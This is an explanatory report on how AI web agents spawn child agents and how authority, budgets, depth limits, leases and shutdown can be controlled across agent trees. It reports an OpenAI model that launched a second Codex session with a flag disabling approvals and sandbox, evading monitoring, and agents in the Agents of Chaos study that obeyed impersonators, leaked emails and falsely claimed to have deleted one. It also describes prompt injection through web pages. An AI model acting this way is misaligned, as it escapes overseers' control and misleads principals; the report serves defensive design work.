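# Web agents that create other agents: control, containment and accountability

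## What web agents are and how one creates another

A web agent is an AI system that acts on websites and online services for a user. It opens pages, fills in forms, buys things and often writes and runs code. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, it keeps going until it finishes the task or something halts it. Many web agents can now start other agents to share the work, so a single request may lead to several programs acting in the user's name, including some the user never asked for. Whether anyone can direct those programs, stop them and answer for what they do depends a good deal on how one agent starts another.

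### The parts of an agent

In this report, an agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing its next action toward a goal without a person approving each step. The model only takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text, so a surrounding program, which developers call the scaffold or harness, performs its actions. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a web address or runs a command, the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new text. Then the model runs again. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on this basic cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. The systems gave their models between 0 and 37 tools, but every one that left the model any autonomy let it read, search, edit and execute code.

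An agent also needs memory and, for most useful tasks, credentials. Its memory is mostly the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, though some products add files of notes that last between sessions. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and browser cookies that let the agent act as its principal, the person or organisation it works for. An agent controlling a browser that is already logged in to an airline account can use that account.

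Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, for example, includes a browser agent. According to Google's *Subagents*, the agent navigates sites, clicks buttons, fills in forms and extracts information using the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that screen readers also use. By default, it runs Chrome with a profile that keeps cookies between sessions, and it stops after 100 actions. The user must confirm form-filling, which keeps a person involved in the most important steps of a purchase. OpenAI's rival product, ChatGPT Work, runs its agents on OpenAI's own machines and gives them access to tools, websites and connectors to a user's other services.

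### One spawn, step by step

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a trip to a conference for at most £600. The agent splits the job and starts three more agents, one for the flight, one for the hotel and one for the train. Starting another agent is called spawning. The agent that spawns is the parent, the agents it starts are its children, and an agent and all its descendants form an agent tree.

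Most public documentation of spawning comes from coding products, but the mechanism does not depend on the task. For example, Gemini CLI's browser agent is a child agent that the main agent calls when a task needs the web. The fullest account of spawning is Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for subagents in its coding agent, Claude Code.

Spawning a child there begins with an ordinary tool call. The parent's model calls a tool named Agent, specifying the kind of child and its task. The harness then starts the child or rejects the request, so a model that requests a hundred children gets only as many as the harness will start.

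The parent writes the child's instructions. By default, the harness gives the child a fresh context containing standing instructions for its role, some project files and the parent's message, but none of the conversation with the user. In the trip example, if the parent tells the hotel child about the £600 ceiling but leaves out the flight and the train, nothing in the child's context shows that two other bookings draw on the same money. If all three children receive messages with the same omission, each could keep to the £600 limit and they could still spend £1,800 between them.

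In Claude Code, a child agent inherits its parent's tools, except for a few that the harness always withholds. One withheld tool lets an agent ask the user questions, so the child handling the hotel cannot ask whether a shared bathroom would do. A developer can withhold more tools. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* explains that in OpenAI's interface for building agents, children inherit the parent's connections to outside services and the credentials for them, and all the agents share one set of files.

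The child may also get a budget, but this usually limits computation rather than money. Claude Code can cap the number of turns a child takes round its loop. OpenAI's Codex can cap the tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill a model's work) used across a whole session and everything it spawns. Vaughan (2026), in *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta*, gives an example with a ceiling of 500,000 tokens. The traveller's £600 limit reaches the three children only as words in a prompt, unless somebody builds a payment control outside the agents.

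The child then works in its own context, by default in the background, while the parent continues its own work. If the child reaches an action that needs permission, the request appears in the user's main session, labelled with the child's name. When the child finishes, it returns a report. Keeping its searches and dead ends out of the parent's context is a large part of the reason for using a child, but it also means the parent judges the work from a summary.

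That summary may contain malicious text, because the child agent working on hotels has been reading unvetted web pages, and a page can include text written to look like instructions for the parent. Claude Code scans each report for passages that imitate its own system messages and adds a header stating that instructions inside the report have no authority from the user. Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious.

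Closing a child ends its run, but the harness keeps the transcript, for 30 days by default. The parent can restart most finished children, with their full history, by sending them a new message. If the user stopped the child by hand, the harness rejects the message and tells the parent that the user cancelled the agent.

### How the products differ

In Codex, a parent agent manages its children while they run. *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a spawn call that takes a message and a task name, with optional settings for the child's role, model, reasoning effort and how much of the parent's conversation to copy. The call returns an address such as "/root/analyzer". The parent can use other tools to message the child, wait for it or interrupt it. Shi, in *Codex source dive subagents*, describes the result as "a tree of named, recoverable threads" and warns against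 thinking of a child as a background function that returns an answer.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is designed around roles. OpenCode's *Agents* describes a role as a short file with a description, a preferred model and a list of permissions. A reviewer role, for example, may read files but not edit them. A parent agent's permissions determine which roles it may launch, and each child agent runs under the permissions of its own role. A developer can also limit the number of steps an agent takes. On the last step, OpenCode removes the agent's tools and has the model write a summary, so a child that runs out of steps still returns a result.

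Gemini CLI is the strictest of the three. Each role appears to the main agent as a tool, and a child must return after 30 turns or 10 minutes unless the user changes those defaults. This seems safer to me for an errand like the trip, because a hotel child stuck on a broken booking page stops even if the parent never checks on it. However, the limits also cut off work that is slow but sound. Google has since introduced a successor, Antigravity CLI, and Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* lists subagents among the features the successor keeps.

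Products also differ in who decides when to spawn an agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* stated that Codex would spawn agents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI also allowed project instructions to trigger delegation in Codex, and let ChatGPT delegate on its own initiative at its highest setting, Ultra. Claude Code and Gemini CLI decide for themselves by matching the task against the descriptions of the available roles. When a product can delegate without being asked, a user may have three agents shopping for travel after requesting only one.

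Developers have not settled whether a child agent may create agents of its own. Claude Code once limited delegation to one level and then, as DEV Community reported, allowed five; the default is now three. OpenCode has become more restrictive. NewReleases' *github anomalyco/opencode v1.18.2* lists a change that stops child agents from creating others unless the user raises a limit. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, permits a deep tree of agents from the start, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. So does Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents on its servers, as described in *Sub-agents*.

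| Product | May a child spawn by default? | Documented by |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Yes, to three layers below the main conversation | Anthropic |
| OpenClaw | Yes, to depth five | OpenClaw |
| Cloudflare's toolkit | Yes | Cloudflare |
| Codex | No, as of June 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenCode | No, since release 1.18.2 | NewReleases |
| Gemini CLI | No, even for a child with access to every tool | Google |

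The entry for Codex is the least certain. Vaughan gave its default depth as three in April, OpenAI gave it as one in June, and OpenAI's documentation as of September lists no depth setting.

### Why developers do it, and what it costs

A web agent may create other agents to save time. Three child agents can search for a flight, a hotel and a train at the same time. It may also create them to specialise, since a child can run on a cheaper model, or with instructions and tools that suit only one job.

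The reason developers stress most for creating child agents is the context window. A long task fills it with search results, logs and error messages. According to OpenAI, this buries useful information under noise ("context pollution"), and the model's performance declines as the conversation fills with less relevant detail ("context rot"). A child agent keeps this material in its own context and returns a page of findings. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a task involves ten or more files, or at least three independent pieces of work.

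The three parts of the trip are linked, because the hotel nights depend on when the flight lands and the train has to meet the flight. OpenAI advises keeping dependent steps in the main agent, and a well-designed parent agent would probably settle the flight before letting the other two children pay for anything.

Delegation also costs money. Each child does its own reasoning and reading, often covering material the parent has already read, and Vaughan estimates that three subagents can easily triple the cost of a task. Claude Code offers a "fork", a child that starts with the parent's entire conversation. Anthropic says a fork costs less than a fresh child when the task needs the same background, because the provider can reuse text it has already processed for the parent.

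### Subagents, persistent copies and hired agents

Companies use "subagent" to mean different things. Awesome Copilot's *Agents and Subagents* defines it as a temporary worker that the main agent launches for a narrower task, but Cloudflare's sub-agents can last for months, and Google's "remote subagents" may belong to someone else. A stricter definition helps with questions of control.

A subagent is a child that does part of its parent's task and normally ends with it. The flight, hotel and train agents are subagents, and so is a fork, even though it begins as a near duplicate of its parent. A persistent copy is a child that keeps running independently of its parent. An agent that the trip agent started on a rented server would be a persistent copy if it kept searching for fares after the user closed the session.

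Agents can also work together without spawning, in two ways. An agent can delegate to one that already exists, such as a hotel chain's booking agent. Agents that different people started separately can also cooperate. For example, the agents of two colleagues going to the same conference might arrange for them to share a taxi. Neither agent is the other's parent, and stopping one does not stop the other. Claude Code already has a limited version of this, in which sessions that one user opened separately can exchange messages.

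These definitions are harder to apply to borderline cases, such as scripts that call a model. Agentless, a system in Rombaut's sample, handles a software bug in a fixed sequence of steps, locating the fault, proposing repairs and ranking them. Rombaut includes it among the coding agents, and finds a continuous range of designs between such pipelines and free-running loops. Under the definition used here, Agentless is not an agent because the programmer chose the order of the steps in advance, so an agent that runs such a script has not spawned another agent.

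If an agent runs a script containing a loop in which a model picks its own actions, it has spawned another agent, and it may have done so without using the tool meant for that purpose. Claude Code, for example, can be started with a single typed command, which an agent with command-line access could presumably issue. Anthropic's cap on simultaneous child agents applies only to those spawned through the Agent tool. A developer who wants to rule out spawning has to restrict the command line as well as remove that tool.

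The trip agent might find hotel prices too high and schedule another check for next week. If the alarm wakes the same agent with its stored notes, no new agent is created. If the alarm starts a new agent with a prompt that the first one wrote, the first agent has spawned another after a delay. The new agent would count as a persistent copy, since the first may be gone by then. A long life alone does not make an agent a persistent copy. In Cloudflare's toolkit, child agents can be long-lived, with their own databases and the ability to schedule their own wake-ups, but they are still subagents because the alarm belongs to the top-level parent and aborting a child also aborts everything below it.

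Passing a task to another company's agent is the hardest case to classify. Gemini CLI can do this through a shared protocol called Agent2Agent, and the other company may well start a new agent for each task. That company chooses the new agent's model and tools and decides when it stops, so this seems better described as delegation than as creating a child agent. If the trip agent asks an airline's agent to book the flight and the user then shuts down the whole agent tree, the airline's agent is outside the tree and may still issue the ticket.

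## What authority a created agent receives

An airline decides what its own booking agent may do. When the trip agent starts a child, the parent and its harness decide what the child may do, and the child acts on permission that the traveller gave to the parent. The child then has delegated authority, which is permission to act for a principal, granted by the principal or by another agent acting for the principal. These grants form a delegation chain, here from the traveller to the trip agent to the child that pays for the hotel.

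### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that each grant in the chain may narrow authority but never widen it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the rule for packaged abilities that call on one another as Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent), where Cap is the set of things each may do. If the rule holds at every step, the tenth agent in a chain can do nothing that the first could not.

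However, every set is a subset of itself, so a child that receives all of its parent's authority obeys the rule. A second requirement, least privilege, addresses this by giving the child only the authority its task needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, recommends both requirements. It would limit operations as well as resources, so that a child might read certain rows of a database without being able to change them. It also suggests "meta-permissions", which control what an agent may pass on. For example, the trip agent may be competent to pay for a hotel but not to decide which other agents should have the card.

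Current products do not guarantee that either requirement is met. The tools that a Claude Code child inherits satisfy the subset rule but may far exceed what the task needs. OpenCode's role-based permissions can break the subset rule. If a parent that can only read files is allowed to launch a child whose role can edit them, the parent can edit files through that child.

### The confused deputy

Excess authority is dangerous even when nobody has stolen a password. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The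 user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between them, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

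AI agents can fail in the same way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who isn't allowed to see the personnel database but asks an agent with administrative access to show everyone's salaries. On the web, the request may come from text in a page or message. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this as a case where the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

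*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The subagent has a valid credential, and the payment service can check the credential but not where the request came from, so it makes the payment.

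A child agent that is given its parent's password or key can reach everything the parent could reach with it. For example, a child created to book hotels that inherits a logged-in browser profile may be able to reach the traveller's email, so an instruction to forward the inbox, hidden on a hotel page, could work. A child with permission only to book hotels might try to follow the same instruction, but it would fail.

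Even so, agents commonly share credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with online services. Only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity.

### Authority over one step and over four

The usual alternative to sharing a password is OAuth, the standard used, for example, when an app requests access to a user's calendar. The user signs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service issues the app a token, a string of characters that represents the approval and normally expires after a set time. The app sends the token with each request and never receives the password.

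This works well for one step, from a user to one app. But if the trip agent delegates to a hotel child, which calls a payment agent, and they all share one token, the service cannot identify which of them is using it. Token exchange is better. The trip agent presents the traveller's token and its own credential, and receives a new token that names both the traveller and the agent acting for them. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, has proposed "on-behalf-of" procedures of this kind.

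Proof of who originally authorized an agent is weaker by the third or fourth step in a chain of delegation. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service along the chain trace authority back to the person who started it. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one grant is labelled "book travel" and the next "make payments", a server cannot automatically tell whether the second is narrower.

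A task also loses context as it passes between agents. Surapani and colleagues describe how each agent summarises the task for the next, and how the final credential may identify a running program but not the user. For example, "Book a refundable room near the venue" could reach the payment agent as an instruction to pay a merchant £220.

Tomašev and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, can give an agent access to all of a tool or none of it. Agent2Agent, another common protocol, which Gemini CLI can use to delegate work to outside agents, has no standard place for a chain of signatures.

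### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Several research groups propose a token whose permissions any holder can narrow but not expand. The idea is older than AI agents. Surapani and colleagues point to macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add conditions before passing them on. Tomašev and colleagues would build on macaroons so that an agent with access to a Google Drive account could give a child agent a token that only allows it to read one folder.

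*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how a service would check a chain of delegated authority. Each agent that delegates signs a token listing the child's limits. When the child uses the token, the service works back from the child to the start of the chain. At each link, it checks that the signature is valid, that the child's limits fit within its parent's and that nobody has revoked the grant. Finally, it checks the signature on the original token. Any failed check invalidates the whole chain. *SentinelAgent* (2026) also adds a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the preceding token to each new one, so that nobody can swap a link unnoticed. It requires a human to make the first grant.

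For the trip, the traveller's token might allow bookings of up to £600 until Friday and permit one further generation of agents. The trip agent would sign a token letting the child agent that books the hotel reserve one room, on fixed dates, for at most £220. If text on a web page led the child to attempt a £400 booking, the service would reject it for exceeding that limit. I think the best argument for this approach is that the rejection would not depend on any model's judgement.

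Adoption is difficult because the hotel's booking service has to understand the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) acknowledges that what counts as a narrower permission depends on the domain. There are also several competing formats. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares its design with others, including a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. That draft focuses on recording the human origin of a chain of delegation.

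### Kinds of delegation

A grant of authority can have different kinds of limits. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) define six kinds of delegation, some of which developers already use.

| Kind | What the hotel child may do | Status |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full | Anything the traveller could do | In use, through shared passwords and keys |
| Scoped | Book hotels only | In use for one step; proposed for chains |
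| Time-limited | Book until Friday | In use, through tokens that expire |
| Depth-bounded | Book, but not delegate further | In use as a spawning limit in some products; proposed as a limit inside tokens |
| Conditional | Book only if the room is refundable | In use in general access-control software; proposed for agent chains |
| Group-approved | Book only if two of three colleagues agree | Proposed for agent chains |

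Scoped delegation is the most developed kind of restricted authority. Surapani and colleagues found that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services can restrict which tools or services an agent uses. But the service that an agent calls receives the agent's identity without the limits set by the agent's human sponsor.

Depth limits on delegation are easy to misread because they can restrict different things. Claude Code's default limit of three layers restricts how many generations of agents can exist, but a child in the third layer may still hold most of the first agent's authority. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, the limit applies to the authority itself, and a depth of zero forbids passing it on.

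Conditions must be checked against facts from a trustworthy source. If the hotel child reports whether the room is refundable, the check only confirms the child's own report. Group approval is the least developed of these. Ibrahim and Li's model relies on a trusted outside check before it admits a delegation, and does not count approvals itself.

### Dividing the £600

The subset rule would not stop the trip agent's three children from overspending. If each may spend up to £600, no child's limit exceeds its parent's, but together they can spend £1,800.

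The rule fails here because money, unlike most permissions, is used up. Three agents can all read the same calendar, but each pound that one child spends leaves a pound less for the others. More careful checking by each child would not help, because *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. For example, if two agents share an unspent budget of 10, each can validly spend 6, for a total of 12.

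One solution is to divide the budget before anyone spends it. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives the exact condition, for a parent with budget B, direct costs c and children with budgets B₁, B₂ and so on:

c + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B

If the trip agent spends nothing itself, it could allot £280 to the flight, £220 to the hotel and £100 to the train, a total of £600. Three allotments of £600 each would fail the test before any child started work. The guarantee holds for any number of generations. If every child and its descendants stay within the child's budget, the parent's whole branch stays within the parent's budget, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

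In *Concordat* (2026), working software subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version let a parent increase its own allowance by assigning a child a negative amount. The developers fixed this in the next version. *Concordat* also relies on the surrounding application to record dollar costs, so a purchase that the application fails to record does not reduce the allowance.

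The other solution is a single ledger that checks the total before each payment. The simplest example is a payment card with a £600 limit that all three children use. *FactGate* (2026) applies the same idea to private data, counting everything that an agent and its descendants learn in one total.

Each method has a drawback. With separate allowances, the flight child can't book a £290 flight even if the hotel child has £40 to spare. With a shared card, the children might spend £290 on the flight and £240 on the hotel, and the card would then decline a £90 train ticket, leaving the traveller within budget but without a train. Booking the flight first and then dividing the remaining money would ease both problems.

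Money therefore needs its own rule alongside the subset rule. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) requires one kind of attenuation for quantities and another for permitted behaviour.

### Whose orders agents obeyed

These mechanisms would matter less if agents could reliably tell who was entitled to command them. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this ability in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, and gave them email accounts, storage, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and each had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

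The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the requests were not obviously harmful. One researcher, claiming to be short of time, got an agent called Ash to give him a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine emails that were unrelated to him. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but, when asked for the whole email containing it, sent the number along with bank and medical details.

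Impersonating Ash's owner also worked, but only on the second attempt. When a researcher changed a Discord display name to the owner's, Ash detected that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of the first attempt. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

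In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to keep a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. Ash followed instructions later added to the document about half the time at first, and every time after the researcher reworded them. Ash removed people from the Discord server and, without prompting, shared the document with other agents.

The agents also refused some requests. Ash would not forge the sender of an email, and another agent would not edit stored messages directly. One agent resisted more than 14 attempts to claim authority with fake system tags. Two agents dismissed an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the email described as compromised.

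The study shows that these failures can happen, but the researchers did not try to measure how often. They also disregarded OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. People had set up all six agents, so the evidence concerns only the first link in a delegation chain. I expect later links to be weaker, since a child agent often sees only its parent's message.

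Attenuating Ash's permissions would not necessarily have stopped the email disclosure, because Ash needed access to the mailbox for its ordinary work. Hardy's remedy fits this case better, since the request would have failed if the stranger had needed to supply a capability for the mailbox.

### What permissions leave out

Agents can book the wrong hotel even when every permission in the chain is valid. People give agents goals, but permissions describe operations. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, the instruction "triage these tickets" does not specify which files an agent may open or whom it may contact, and a permission to read files does not record why the agent needs them. Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination, as when an agent reads a private file and then sends an email.

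One response is to put the purpose into the token. *SentinelAgent* includes the intent as text and as a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Other researchers derive narrow permissions from the user's own sentence, but Surapani and colleagues warn that the sentence may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to excessive permissions. Both methods bring back some of the uncertain interpretation that signed limits were supposed to avoid. I think permissions are better defended on the more modest ground that they limit the harm a misunderstanding can cause. For example, a child agent that may only book one room for £220 could still choose a bad room, but it couldn't spend the rest of the money in the account.

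Circumstances can also change after an agent receives authority. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may use now. If a parent agent turns out to be compromised, its child's token may still be valid and properly limited in scope, so the system needs a rule for restricting the child before anyone revokes the token.

Asking the user for approval could catch some of these mistakes, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests will start approving them without much thought. Surapani and colleagues add that users may respond by telling the system to remember their approval, which recreates the broad authority the requests were meant to prevent.

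Both papers recommend stricter checks for riskier actions. In Surapani and colleagues' version, an agent makes low-risk searches with a narrow token, the service checks medium-risk actions, and a person approves payments and deletions. For the trip, that could mean three approval requests, which is manageable. One request showing the whole itinerary would be better, because a traveller who saw three separate £600 limits might approve each without noticing the total.

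Human approval would be harder to manage for a hundred child agents. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that sending approval requests to a user's device can keep pace with autonomous agents. *FactGate* still requires a person to approve every child's grant, so the number of approvals limits the size of the tree.

The principal may also be unable to see past the first delegate. This is less of a problem inside one harness, which can keep every child's transcript, than when agents belong to different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, observes that one organisation governing all the agents can reach every agent, but can no longer do so once other organisations' agents join. If the trip agent hires a travel company's agent, which then hires a third agent, the travel company may not want to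 reveal its supplier.

Tomašev and colleagues propose passing accountability along the chain by attestation. The travel company's agent would monitor the third agent's work and send the trip agent a signed report on it. The trip agent would check the travel company's own work, and then check that the company had properly verified the third agent's. Because the trip agent would not monitor the third agent itself, it would need grounds for trusting the company's checks, such as certification by an independent body.

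A signature proves who issued a report, but not that the report is true. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the agent Ash said it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner then found the email still in the mailbox. Attestation therefore works best when someone can check the result independently, for instance by looking up a booking reference on the hotel's site. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend dividing tasks until each result is verifiable.

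For long chains, they add a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the principal for fresh authority. Stopping gives the traveller another request to read. Accepting liability helps only if a person or company is answerable for the agent and can pay. Whether anyone is answerable is partly a question for the law of agency.

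## Limiting how many agents are created and stopping them all

Narrow permissions do not keep a group of agents small. A child agent booking a hotel that may spend only £220 could start ten more agents to read reviews, if its harness allows that, and each of those could start ten more. Somebody then has to pay for them, keep track of them and shut them down if the traveller cancels the trip.

### How fast a tree grows

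Suppose every agent starts b children, down to a depth of d layers below the first agent. The first layer then holds b agents, the next holds b², and so on. Adding the layers gives the size of the whole tree, for any b above one:

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

If agents create five children each, down to a depth of three, the tree holds 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With a depth of one, it holds six.

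| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 364 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

Depth usually matters more than width. In the 156-agent tree, letting each parent create six agents instead of five raises the total to 259, but adding a fourth layer raises it to 781. Of the original 156 agents, 125 are in the last layer, where the user's request reaches them only through messages that three other agents wrote.

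These numbers are maximums, since few agents have five useful tasks to delegate. But by default, Claude Code allows three layers and OpenClaw allows five, so the larger totals are possible unless another limit applies.

### What each limit prevents and misses

A depth limit prevents an endless chain in which each agent passes its job to a new one. It doesn't limit how many children each agent can create, so one agent could still create a thousand in a single layer. It can also miss agents created without the official spawning tool.

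OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of new monitoring on an internal model built to work for long periods. To use a command-line tool for Linear, a project-tracking service, the model started another agent by launching a second Codex session. It also added a flag, unnecessary for the job, that turns off Codex's approval requests and sandbox. The monitoring missed this, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity.

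A cap on simultaneous agents protects against a sudden surge in load or cost, but it does not limit the total number created. If ten agents may run at once and each takes five minutes, 120 can run in an hour and 2,880 in a day. The cap can also cause a deadlock. If ten parents fill all ten places and each is waiting for a child that cannot start, none of them finishes. A harness can avoid this by rejecting the request for a child, which leaves the parent to do the work itself.

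Time limits stop agents that get stuck, but a payment takes seconds, so a ten-minute limit does little to prevent a bad purchase. A limit that restarts for each child also doesn't limit how long the whole tree runs, because an agent in its ninth minute can start a child with ten minutes of its own. A single deadline for the whole tree, such as five o'clock, prevents this.

A limit on the total tokens used in a session also limits the number of agents, since every agent uses some. If each agent needs at least 20,000 tokens to read its instructions and do anything useful, a limit of 500,000 allows at most 25 agents, however they are arranged. The limit does not prevent harm that takes very few tokens, such as sending a damaging email. It also does not cover tokens it does not track, such as those used when a child agent calls another company's model with a different key.

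The shared deadline and the total budget are probably the most useful of these limits for an errand like the trip, because they apply to the whole tree of agents. The other limits mainly make failures smaller and easier to notice.

### Telescript's permits

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that could move from one computer to another while running. The best-known system was Telescript, which the company General Magic released in 1994. Its agents followed procedures that a programmer had written and contained no AI model.

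*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) explains that a program can reduce network messages by travelling to the server it needs to use. If a user's computer deletes n old files from a server by remote command, the two machines exchange 2(n + 1) messages: a request and a reply to list the files, and another pair for each deletion. An agent that travels to the server can do the same job with one message. The paper also gives the code for a shopping agent that goes to an electronic warehouse, waits for a product's price to fall to a level the client has set, and returns with the result.

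Telescript used permits to protect servers from visiting programs that could create more programs. A permit was data specifying what an agent could do and how many resources it could use. It could cap the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its total computation, which White calls its allowance. It could also grant or withhold the right to create other agents. An agent with that right could give its creations only capabilities it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them. Telescript therefore combined attenuation with a shared budget about thirty years before researchers proposed the same combination for AI agents.

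The engine, the program that executed the agents' instructions, enforced the permits. It blocked any action an agent had no right to take, and destroyed any agent that exceeded a limit in its permit, such as its allowance. The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the region (a set of places under one operator) could each assign a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. A region could also prevent agents from being created on its computers, or control their number.

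White's shopping agent puts a temporary permit on itself that limits the shopping to 90% of its time and computation, because sudden destruction would leave the client with nothing. An agent that breaks a self-imposed permit is notified instead of destroyed, so the shopping agent can use the remaining 10% to return home and report what went wrong.

Telescript faded mostly for commercial reasons. The hand-held devices that used it, such as Sony's Magic Link, sold poorly. Their agents could visit only AT&T's PersonaLink service, over a slow dial-up connection, and AT&T dropped the service in 1996. The strict authorisation also tied each device closely to the service, which made new applications hard to deploy.

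Tardo and Valente (1996), in *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, considered Telescript safe enough for a first generation of applications under certain operating restrictions. Safely hosting arbitrary programs that nobody had seen before was still a goal.

Meanwhile the Web was growing. A year after Telescript's debut, White was already discussing agents in terms of the Web in an interview with the trade journal Pen-Based Computing. White notes in his paper that travelling agents offer the greatest advantage on slow, unreliable or expensive networks, so better connections probably weakened the case for them.

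Today's web agents generally run in one place and send requests to websites. A hotel's site can therefore only refuse their requests, whereas a Telescript region could inspect a visiting agent's permit and destroy the agent. Limits on lifetime and spawning have to come from the harness, or from whoever supplies the model and the machine.

### Orphan agents

Lange's *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* (2007) lists independence from the creating process as a benefit of mobile agents. If the user's computer crashed or lost its connection, the agent could keep running. The same independence produces orphan agents, which are child agents still running after their parent has stopped.

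Stopping a parent agent may not stop its children, because they are often separate programs, sometimes on separate machines. On Linux and similar operating systems, ending a program does not by default end the programs it started. A parent that crashes cannot send its children a stop message, and a message it sends before then may not arrive. If the only list of children was in the parent's memory, it is lost when the parent ends. A child that the parent started from the command line may never have been listed.

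A harness can solve much of this by keeping its own record of every agent and the tree it belongs to. When stopping a tree, it is safer to block new spawning throughout it and then stop agents from the top down. If an operator stops the children first, their parent may treat the loss as an ordinary failure and start replacements.

Stop commands can also be too broad. In the same test at OpenAI, the model tried to clear many stuck file searches with a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in that computing environment. The command timed out without running. If it had run, it could have ended useful work along with the stuck searches.

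### The length of a lease

A lease is permission to run that expires unless it is renewed at set intervals. An agent that loses contact stops by default, so stopping every agent does not require finding each one.

How quickly the tree stops depends on who does the renewing. Suppose each lease lasts 60 seconds and each agent checks only with its immediate parent. In the worst case, the first agent, or root, stops just after renewing its child's lease:

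- The child can run for another 60 seconds, and it renews the grandchild's lease just before stopping.
- The grandchild can run until 120 seconds after the root stopped, and it does the same for its own child.
- That third-generation agent can run until 180 seconds after the root stopped.

An agent in generation g can keep running after the root agent stops for up to g times the length of the lease. With a one-minute lease, an agent in generation five can run for up to five more minutes.

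If every agent renews its lease with the root instead, no agent can renew after the root stops, and the whole tree ends within 60 seconds. The drawback is traffic, because each of the 155 descendants in the 156-agent tree must contact the root at least once a minute.

Another method gives the same 60-second bound without this traffic. A parent can still renew its child's lease, but never for longer than the time left on its own. If the hotel agent has 20 seconds left, it can grant its child at most 20 seconds. This is attenuation applied to time, and it ensures that no descendant can outlast the final lease the root granted. Agents further down have to renew more often, because the leases they receive may be short.

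All of these figures depend on clocks agreeing and on something outside the agent enforcing the expiry. For example, the harness can stop calling the model, or a service can reject an expired credential. An instruction in the prompt to stop after 60 seconds would work only if the model followed it. A copy on a machine that the deployer does not control may have nothing outside it to enforce the expiry.

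### Ending, revoking and undoing

Suppose the traveller cancels everything at noon. The flight agent has already bought a ticket, the hotel agent is halfway through a booking form, and the train agent has scheduled a fare check for Friday.

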